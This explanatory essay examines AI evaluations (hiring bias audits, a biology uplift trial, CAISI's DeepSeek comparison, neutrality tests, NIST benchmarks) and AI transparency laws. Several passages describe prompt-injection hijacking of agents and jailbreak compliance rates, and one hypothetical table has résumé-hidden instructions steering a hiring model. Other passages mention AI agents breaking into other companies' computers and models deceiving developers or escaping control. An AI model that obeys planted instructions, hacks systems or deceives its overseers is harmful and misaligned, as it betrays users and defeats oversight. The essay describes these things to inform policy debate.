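Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement.

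The auditor normally starts with records of past applicants, which give each person's sex, race or ethnicity and the tool's decision. For every group the auditor calculates two numbers:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidance, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The tool would have had to advance 48 women to reach 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the federal agency that uses the rule calls it "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

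Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says that the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit finds. Under this law, an employer with a ratio of 0.67 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a different city agency handles those complaints. A company that advertises a "passed" bias audit is therefore applying a standard that Local Law 144 does not contain. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that awarded passes, and none of its published audits reported a failure.

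When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

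Missing answers are a bigger problem in practice, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If *n* people from a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and another *x* applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). If the example above also had 50 applicants of unknown sex, the rate for women could be as low as 40/150 or as high as 90/150. With the men's rate held at 0.60, the women's impact ratio could then be anything from 0.44 to 1. The auditor is not allowed to narrow this range by guessing people's sex from their names, because DCWP forbids inferred data.

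Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. In 83% of them, some applicants' sex or race was missing. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, always in a comparison that involved race. Where the audits disclosed how many answers were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the unlikely worst case that everyone who gave no answer belonged to the same group. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that those applicants resembled the others.

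A few of the audits had no clear connection to the tool's decisions about real people. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and DCWP set no requirements for such data. One audit used applicant scores from a random-number generator. Another tested the tool on data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Even real records may come mostly from other companies, since employers that use the same tool can pool their data. Those employers can set different cut-off scores, so a pooled ratio may not describe any one of them well.

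The number of employers that comply is hard to establish. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the documents of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants should receive. These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool falls under the legal definition, and one that concludes it does not has nothing to post. Outsiders cannot tell such an employer from one that ignores the law.

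The city had the power to investigate but made little use of it. The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, DCWP examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The auditors also placed test calls to the city's complaints line, which misdirected 75% of them. DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the early priorities of the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

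Even a perfect audit would not explain why the ratio was 0.67. The women who applied might have had less experience, or the tool might mark down women's names. Researchers can check the second possibility by submitting the same profile twice and changing only the name. *AgentFairBench* (2026) does this with synthetic profiles and AI agents, and describes the method as a pre-release screen that complements an audit. If the decision changes with the name, that is evidence about how the tool decides, but it does not show how many real women the tool has rejected, which the impact ratio measures.

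### The human-uplift trial

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. The easiest way is to ask the model questions. The AI Safety Institute gave models 101 questions on microbiology and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This was good evidence that models had learned more biology, but a would-be attacker can also find a lot of biology with a search engine.

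Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from the model, beyond what existing tools provide. To measure it, much as in a drug trial, testers divide people at random into two groups, give only one group the model, set both groups the same tasks and compare the success rates. Without the comparison group, the testers would credit the model with successes that people could have had anyway. Some early work lacked a comparison group, including a study of cyber-attacks in which the AI Safety Institute and the security company Trail of Bits relied on experts' judgement of how much a model would help a novice.

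*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off. Each participant worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

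The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). There was no significant difference on any single task either, though people with models did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without.

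These results are weaker evidence of safety than they may look. Only nine people in the trial succeeded, so chance could easily have hidden an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters and with models more than doubling them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval again included the possibility of no effect. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

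Someone who opposes new duties on developers can accurately quote the 5.2% and 6.6%, and someone who fears engineered pandemics can just as accurately quote the faster progress. On balance, the trial shows that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists but probably helped them a little. The transcripts suggest the help was limited because models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

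The trial doesn't show what would happen with newer models that make fewer such mistakes, or with trained biologists as users. It was also slow. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers had released newer models by then. An eight-week trial would not fit into the 30 days of early access that the US order of June 2026 allows officials.

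Governments therefore still rely on question sets, sometimes described in the vocabulary of trials. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with the US Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best scored roughly 67%. A research lead at the company said the aim was to learn how much "uplift" a novice could get. But the benchmark scores models' answers, so any gain to a novice has to be inferred from them. Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason to be cautious about that inference, because leading models had already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks.

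It also matters who runs the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by developers or firms they choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because the British institute has tested models itself, and Hong and colleagues published their trial independently of any developer's release decision. The objection is fair for most of what a company publishes when it launches a model, and it applies equally to audits in New York, where the employer or vendor picks the auditor.

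### The assessment of a rival's models

In 2025 the government gave the same federal centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the task of comparing American models with Chinese ones. On 30 September that year, it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

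CAISI's evaluation covered several different measurements under one title, including ability and cost. CAISI found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. It also found that one American model was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

Two measurements concerned security. In tests of hijacking, which is prompt injection against an AI agent, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In tests of jailbreaking, where the user tries to get the model to ignore its restrictions, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when one common technique was used, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four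 times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a recommendation about what to buy, and some of the five measurements support it better than others. The hijacking result matters to any company that lets an agent read its email. The jailbreaking result matters more to the public than to the buyer, whose own staff may never make a malicious request. A ratio such as "12 times" also omits the baseline failure rate, and a buyer would need to know whether the American agents failed once in a hundred attempts or once in ten.

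One objection is that the comparison favours closed products. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a company can run the models on its own computers and add its own filters, while users reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through services the developers control. The reply is that CAISI also tested gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes, and that many companies will use a free model as it comes. This answers the objection for jailbreaking and hijacking, but not for the test of political narratives. That test looked for only one government's narratives, so a model that faithfully repeated American official claims would have scored well.

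The harder problem is that the evaluator works for one of the competitors. A government can measure a rival's product honestly, and there is no sign in these numbers that CAISI did otherwise, but it chooses which weaknesses to look for. A Chinese institute could publish an equally accurate report on the weaknesses of American models, perhaps on price or on whether foreign users can run them without permission. The comparison is still useful to a defence official because, unlike a bias audit or an uplift trial, it shows which weaknesses the country would take on if its companies adopted the rival's technology.

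### The test for political neutrality

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). As Vance did in Paris, the order cites an image generator that changed the race of historical figures.

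The order did not prescribe a test, and the detailed guidance that the White House budget office issued in December 2025 relies largely on paperwork and contract terms. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as the acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and must give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. A vendor that does not comply can lose the contract. Here, "evaluation" may mean that an official reads what the vendor has written about its model.

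An agency could measure neutrality directly with pairs of requests. It might ask a model for a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage and then for one against it. A person or another model would compare the two for length, quality and willingness to help, without knowing which side the tester prefers. The agency would then calculate the share of pairs in which both sides got equal treatment. The name-swapping test for hiring tools works the same way, but it changes the name instead of the political position.

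The method works for questions of policy but not for questions of fact, where it works badly. If the paired prompts are "explain why vaccines cause autism" and "explain why they don't", a model that helps equally with both scores perfectly on neutrality but violates the principle of truth-seeking. Someone has to decide in advance which questions have two respectable sides, and people with different politics will disagree about which ones do. The order makes one such decision by naming DEI as a dogma and giving no example from the political right.

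"Bias" also means different things in New York and Washington. The city's auditors look at what happens to groups of people, whatever the software's makers intended. The order mainly addresses opinions that developers build in. These two meanings can conflict. A vendor that saw an impact ratio of 0.67 might retrain its model to advance more women. But the order's description of DEI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and a cautious vendor with federal customers might wonder whether the retraining falls under it. The agency and eventually a court would decide that, but the vendor could not work out which rule to follow from a promise to remove bias from its model.

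### The measurement of plain performance

Many evaluations have nothing to do with harm. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses the centre that tested DeepSeek, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) describes it as a neutral third party that measures how well models perform "meaningful tasks". Some participants supply data and a task, and others supply models. NIST keeps the data private so that developers cannot train on the answers, and posts the scores on a public leaderboard.

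The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the tests' sizes and measures. In the first, a model reads images that help physicists tune quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons, and NIST calculates its average squared error over 641 trials. In the second, a model checks images of variations in human DNA, and NIST calculates its error rate over 10,000 trials. In the third, a model judges whether pictures from a video show a public-safety event.

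NIST's specification for the video test shows how much judgement a performance score can contain. NIST (2026) gives a model three frames from a scripted video and asks for a yes or no. A false alarm wastes a dispatcher's time, and a miss means that the dispatcher never hears about the event. NIST combines the two error rates, and a lower score is better:

score = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate

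The weight β depends on how much worse a false alarm is than a miss and on how rare real events are. The specification treats a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss and assumes that 1% of cases are real events, so β is 20 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 1,980.

A program that always answers "no" misses every event, raises no false alarms and scores 1, where lower is better. The test has 3,000 sets of frames, so each false alarm adds at least 0.66 to a model's score. A model that caught every event but raised two false alarms would score at least 1.32 and rank below the program that always answers "no". If NIST had weighted a miss 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, β would be 4.95, and a model that caught every event would beat that program even with false alarms in almost a fifth of the uneventful cases. Dispatchers with hundreds of cameras may well prefer the stricter weighting, since false alarms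 add up when events are rare. But the specification opens with the loss of life that a slow response can cause. Which model has "better performance" therefore depends on how the formula weighs dispatchers' time against the risk to people in danger.

NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting a similar result on new tasks or data, and add that a score does not endorse a product. Such warnings are easy to overlook. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) told its readers that the programme focuses on "AI model safety analysis", although the three tests measure accuracy on images and none measures harm that a model might do. NIST's website has since changed its label for what is being tested, and now describes AITE as a testbed for "super intelligence" models.

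### One hiring model, five evaluations

A hypothetical company sells a model for sorting job applications, built on a Chinese model with published weights. It wants customers in New York and in the federal government. It commissions all five kinds of evaluation. The results below are invented.

| Evaluation | What the testers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Compare selection rates for 100 men and 100 women | Impact ratio of 0.67 for women |
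| Human-uplift trial | Set novices laboratory tasks, with the model or with the internet alone | No measurable uplift |
| Comparison with a US model | Hide instructions to the software in 100 résumés | It obeys 36; the US model obeys 3 |
| Political neutrality | Submit 100 pairs of résumés that differ only in the party the applicant volunteered for | Same decision in 98 pairs |
| Performance | Ask it to predict managers' decisions on 1,000 past applications | 920 correct, the best score of any product |

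The model does well on uplift, neutrality and performance. It does badly against the US model, because an applicant who hides a line of text in a résumé has more than a one-in-three chance of influencing the decision. It fails the four-fifths rule on bias, but the employer satisfies Local Law 144 by publishing the audit and notifying applicants.

The best result and one of the worst may have the same cause. The performance test measures agreement with past managers, and if those managers favoured men, a model that predicts their decisions accurately will favour men too. Retraining it to advance more women could raise the impact ratio but lower the performance score, and an engineer who saw only the leaderboard would then call the model worse.

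The uplift trial was unlikely to find anything, since the company had trained a small model to read résumés. The result is accurate and reassuring, but it concerns a danger that no customer had in mind. The neutrality test is more relevant but covers only party politics, so it could miss a model that treats Republicans and Democrats alike while scoring women in both parties lower.

The company's brochure could accurately state that independent experts had evaluated the product for bias, safety, security, neutrality and performance. Neither a rejected applicant nor the employer's lawyer would learn anything from that sentence about the applicant's chances. The employer's security staff might read it and connect the model to the employer's email. Each of them needs the number from one particular row of the table.

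## Transparency

In AI policy, transparency means disclosing information about an AI system or the company behind it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a nebulous concept" and warns that imprecision about its meaning causes confusion. Laws have made it more precise, but they differ in what a company has to disclose, who receives the information and what the recipient can do with it. A company can therefore comply fully with one transparency law without meeting any of another's requirements.

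### Five duties to disclose

The simplest duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and other systems that interact with people so that users know by the start of the conversation that they are talking to AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. A bank customer who sees such a notice still does not know who built the chatbot's model or how often it gives bad advice, but she can ask for a human or double-check the answers.

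Someone who is refused credit needs to know why. The US credit rules known as Regulation B are much older than today's AI, but they cover lenders that use it. A lender generally must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and the applicant is entitled to the specific, principal reasons. "You did not reach the required score on our system" is not enough, but "you missed several recent payments" could be. A specific reason helps the applicant correct an error in her records or improve her chances next time. But each explanation goes to one person about one decision, so a lender could give a thousand accurate explanations without the public learning that its model refuses women more often than men. The EU AI Act contains a comparable right to an explanation for decisions that rely on high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. EU lawmakers agreed in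 2026 to postpone the main rules for those systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

Novelists and photographers want to know whether developers trained models on their work. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must cover twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data include copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. This can help a novelist decide whether to investigate further or sue. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so she may learn that the developer used copyrighted books but not whether hers was one of them. The EU AI Act requires a similar public summary for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's template for it includes the internet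 domains from which the developer took the most material. A newspaper might find its own site on that list, but a novelist whose book came from a pirated collection probably would not find her name.

Risk plans and incident reports are meant for people who worry about large-scale harm. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The Act defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped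 its developer's control. The definition does not cover discrimination in hiring, however many people it affects.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act defines these incidents narrowly. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026, the developer would usually have to report it only if someone was physically hurt, or if the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes many of the same requirements, with a reporting deadline of 72 hours. The Federation of American Scientists lists both acts, along with the EU AI Act and Connecticut's Senate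 Bill 5, among the laws behind a growing consensus that evaluation will be central to governing frontier AI.

Vendors owe the remaining duty to government buyers. Under the federal neutrality rules for language models, a vendor can disclose any political judgements built into its model by giving the agency documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Under the same rules, agencies should avoid demanding the model weights where practicable. An official can check the system prompt for a slant, but the rules give citizens who use the agency's chatbot no right to see it.

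### Three Californian laws with one word in common

AB 2013 and SB 53 both have "transparency" in their titles, and the largest developers have to obey both, but the laws don't require any of the same disclosures. AB 2013 covers only training data. SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and the largest developers must also disclose their plans for and assessments of catastrophic risk. The closest the laws come to overlapping is that SB 53 asks for a model's intended uses, while AB 2013 asks how the datasets further the system's intended purpose.

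A third law, SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, has been in effect since August 2026. It applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and is meant to help people recognise AI-made pictures, video and sound. Providers must offer a free detection tool and embed a hidden record in each file that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, and the time of creation. Neither of the other two laws requires any of this.

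A candidate for the state legislature who promised "AI transparency" could have meant any of the three. A novelist who supported SB 53 because of its title would learn nothing from it about her books, and someone who fears engineered pandemics would find no risk assessment in an AB 2013 summary. Both could reasonably feel misled by the word, though each law roughly matches its full title.

### Telling the government but not the public

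SB 53 also keeps some information from the public. The Act exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary, starting in 2027, that does not identify the companies. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, Partnership on AI argues that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on this kind of private disclosure. It examined what 13 developers and other providers publish and found that the public has more information than ever on how people use AI, but still cannot tell how common serious incidents are. For example, providers report AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

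Private disclosure can be more informative than public disclosure. A company that writes for the public has reason to leave out whatever might help a competitor or a plaintiff. Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits is one reason developers publish less about their models' risks than about their abilities. An official bound to secrecy can receive the unreleased model and test it. Outsiders then have to trust that the official chose good tests and acted on the results.

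The largest arrangement of this kind in the United States is the testing framework under Executive Order 14409, through which developers can give officials early access to their models. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for terms that protect the developer's intellectual property and limit what the officials may disclose. A developer can also ask whether the framework covers a model under development, and can help the government choose "trusted partners" that use the model early to strengthen their own cyber defences. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell the public anything.

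On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when testing would start, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Under the order, the benchmarks and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework itself is not. A White House official acknowledged this distinction but told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast them to everyone".

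The next day, officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During a review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which would make the tests more realistic but leave less time to fix any problems.

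Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus published the first page under a subtitle that described the framework as revealed "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models. In November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

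### How much of the framework needs to be secret?

The best case for secrecy concerns the tests themselves. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking benchmarks could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. Publication would also spoil the tests, because a developer could train its model on the answers or keep its score just under the threshold. NIST keeps the data for its AITE image tests, which don't involve hacking, private to prevent training on the answers.

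A columnist for Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early access to new models, and so a head start in learning what they can do in cyber-attack and defence. The columnist adds that the government would want to keep this knowledge private anyway. On this view, the framework is more like intelligence work than a safety certificate, and nobody expects intelligence agencies to publish their findings. But the columnist concedes that drug approval and car crash tests are not secret, and that hiding the whole process does not inspire confidence.

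Members of the national-security camp can want publication in one case and secrecy in another. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) supports a central role for the National Security Agency (NSA) in protecting American systems. It also treats government findings about DeepSeek's models as useful to businesses that want to avoid unsafe Chinese products. These positions are consistent because publishing a weakness in a rival's model warns American buyers, while publishing one in an American model might help an attacker. But American businesses also buy from American developers, and they could use similar warnings about those products.

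None of these arguments justifies hiding the procedure. An attacker gains little from knowing how long a review may last, which official decides or how a company can appeal. Before publication, officials could remove details that might help a thief, such as where the government stores a model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review powerful models before release, and proposes keeping the technical findings classified while disclosing the existence, length and outcome of each review. She also wants the government to publish its reasons when it restricts a model, and to report each year how many models it has reviewed.

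De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, so that companies know whether the rules apply to them, while keeping its assessment methods secret. The comparison works less well for AI than she suggests. Key length is easy to check, but finding out how well a model hacks requires testing it, and a precise threshold for that ability would reveal something about the tests. A threshold based on computing power would be easy to publish, but De Mooy notes that developers can stay under it or add abilities through further training that uses little computing power. The precedent therefore supports publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review more than it supports publishing an exact score.

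The accountability case for transparency is also about government power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the "voluntary" framework has to be judged with that action in mind. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and other developers can infer what might happen to a company that refuses. The article describes a hypothetical administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or that holds back a model that competes with one the president has invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that under the present rules nobody outside the government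 would know if it had.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that only large companies can plan around the rules, because they have read them and most open-source developers have not. This is partly right. A start-up with a closed model and no invitation to the August meeting cannot find out whether its next product will face a month's review. But open models are reportedly exempt, so their developers have less need to read the rules, and some small firms did attend the meeting. De Mooy raises a related problem with the trusted partners, the roughly 100 organisations that have early access to models. The government has published no criteria for choosing them, so a hospital or university that was left out does not know what it would have to change to qualify.

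People who otherwise disagree about most of AI policy share this complaint. Stan says the coalition that wants the framework published runs from left to right. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, whose site carries *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, objects that the public cannot scrutinise the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. An opponent of licensing whose comments appear in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* considers the order a mistake and a defeat for the administration's accelerationists, and is just as angry that the details are classified. The critic points out that most employees of AI companies do not have security clearances, so the people who build the models may not know the rules either. The two would still disagree after publication, since one would use the text to demand stricter tests and the other to have the tests abolished.

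De Mooy suggests that if the reviewing agencies fail to report, they should have to notify Congress or an inspector general, the official who investigates an agency from within. Legislators could then privately review individual cases that the public cannot see, to check whether officials treat companies equally. This would answer some of the fears about favouritism, but it would not help a bank or hospital that has built its services on a model and wants to know whether the government is about to withdraw it.

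### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose to the public. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton released the third and latest edition in December 2025. Of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the Index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item separately, and the companies could then respond. The companies' corrections and extra disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points, so a high score partly reflects how much effort a company put into responding to the Index.

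Developers earn points for disclosing a practice, generally regardless of whether the practice is good. A developer can earn the point for risk thresholds by publishing them, however much danger they allow. It can also earn a point without supplying the information, if it states that another company holds the figure and names that company. For example, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much electricity it used to train a model, but it can get credit for naming the cloud provider. The name helps a regulator who wants to know where to ask next, but an environmental group still doesn't learn how much electricity the training took.

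Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because they kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several of the others stricter. Particular cases are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies have also become less cooperative, with 30% of those the researchers approached agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced.

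The indicators cover some camps' questions better than others. Several matter most to the catastrophic-risk camp, including those on risk thresholds, outside testing before release, the effectiveness of safeguards and whistleblower protection. For the national-security camp, indicators cover measures against theft, the largest government contracts and the earlier models a model is derived from. For the fairness camp, they cover the pay and working conditions of the people who produce training data and the mix of languages in that data, but none is specifically about whether a model's results differ by sex or race. Earlier editions covered tests for unintended harms, such as bias, separately from tests for malicious use. The 2025 edition merges them, so a developer may be able to earn the risk-evaluation point with weapons tests alone.

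The light-regulation camp might like the Index's method better than its conclusions. The Index works through reputation and creates no legal duty, and customers can compare suppliers using its indicators on development costs, terms of use and technical compatibility. But Wan and colleagues doubt that market forces will improve disclosure on many topics, and suggest that governments consider intervening.

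Eight of the 13 companies disclose how they protect their flagship model's weights from theft or unauthorised release, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason to withhold other information. Wan and colleagues believe that companies can meet this indicator with little or no loss of security. An earlier study they cite found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the Biden administration to protect their weights had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. Companies seem able to describe their safeguards for model weights in general terms, which suggests that the government could describe its testing procedure in the same way.

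The total score hides large differences between topics. The table gives the share of indicators that three companies satisfied on five of them.

| Topic | Who is likely to need it | OpenAI | Alibaba | AI21 Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its training data | Copyright holders | 8% | 17% | 92% |
| Size, languages and subjects of the data | Researchers looking for gaps | 0% | 20% | 0% |
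| Basic facts about the model, such as its size and design | Engineers and buyers | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Risks and how the company tested for them | Fairness and catastrophic-risk camps | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Monitoring after release | Regulators and security researchers | 71% | 0% | 71% |

OpenAI scores fairly well on risks but discloses almost nothing that a novelist could use. Alibaba scores zero on risks, but it publishes its model's weights and describes the model's design, so an engineer in another country can learn a great deal about the model. Disclosure can vary even within a broad topic such as data, where AI21 Labs satisfies 11 of the 12 indicators on how it acquired its data and none of the five on what the data contain. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests on which it reports scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good result comes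 from memorization.

Because every indicator counts equally, a company could withhold everything one audience needs to know and still rank near the top. Twenty of the 100 indicators concern training data. A developer that disclosed everything else would score 80 and rank second, behind IBM, while copyright holders would learn nothing about what it had collected. Another 20 indicators cover risks, safeguards, monitoring and accountability. A developer that withheld only those would also score 80, and the public would have no account of how the model had failed or what the company had done wrong.

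## What changed when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Britain's then technology secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its initials, AISI, and its chair. The government had opened it fifteen months earlier, and comparing the papers from the two dates shows fairly exactly what the old and new names covered.

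### The plan of 2023

Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, traces it to a Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalls them warning that AI was improving ever faster and would deeply affect people's work, how the state is run and the country's defences.

Bias and discrimination were a small part of the AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) original official remit. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a UK government press release of 2 November 2023, promised that AISI would explore "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding paper for AISI, set four priorities for testing: whether models could help criminals and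 other attackers, how they affected society, how easily people could break their safeguards, and whether they could escape human control. Bias and discrimination were two of the six items under the heading on society.

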